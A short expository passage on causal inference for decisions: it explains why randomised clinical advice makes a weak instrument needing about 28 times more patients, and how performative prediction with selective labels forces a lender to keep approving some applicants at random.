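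Random advice is easier to justify than random treatment and could serve as an instrument, like the assignment of loan officers, but a weak one. If advice changes the treatment in only 18.8% of cases, its effect on survival is only 18.8% as large as the treatment's. A study then needs about 28 times as many patients (1/0.188²), so the trial of 400 patients would need about 11,000. The calculation also assumes that the advice affects patients only by making the recommended plan more likely, which isn't true if it also leads clinicians to choose neighbouring plans.

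The people affected by a decision can change their behaviour too. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes a model that applicants may respond to, and who sees outcomes only for the applicants the model accepts. If borrowers learn which details raise their score and respond, a random sample taken beforehand no longer describes them. The bank therefore has to keep approving a few applicants at random for as long as the agent is in use.
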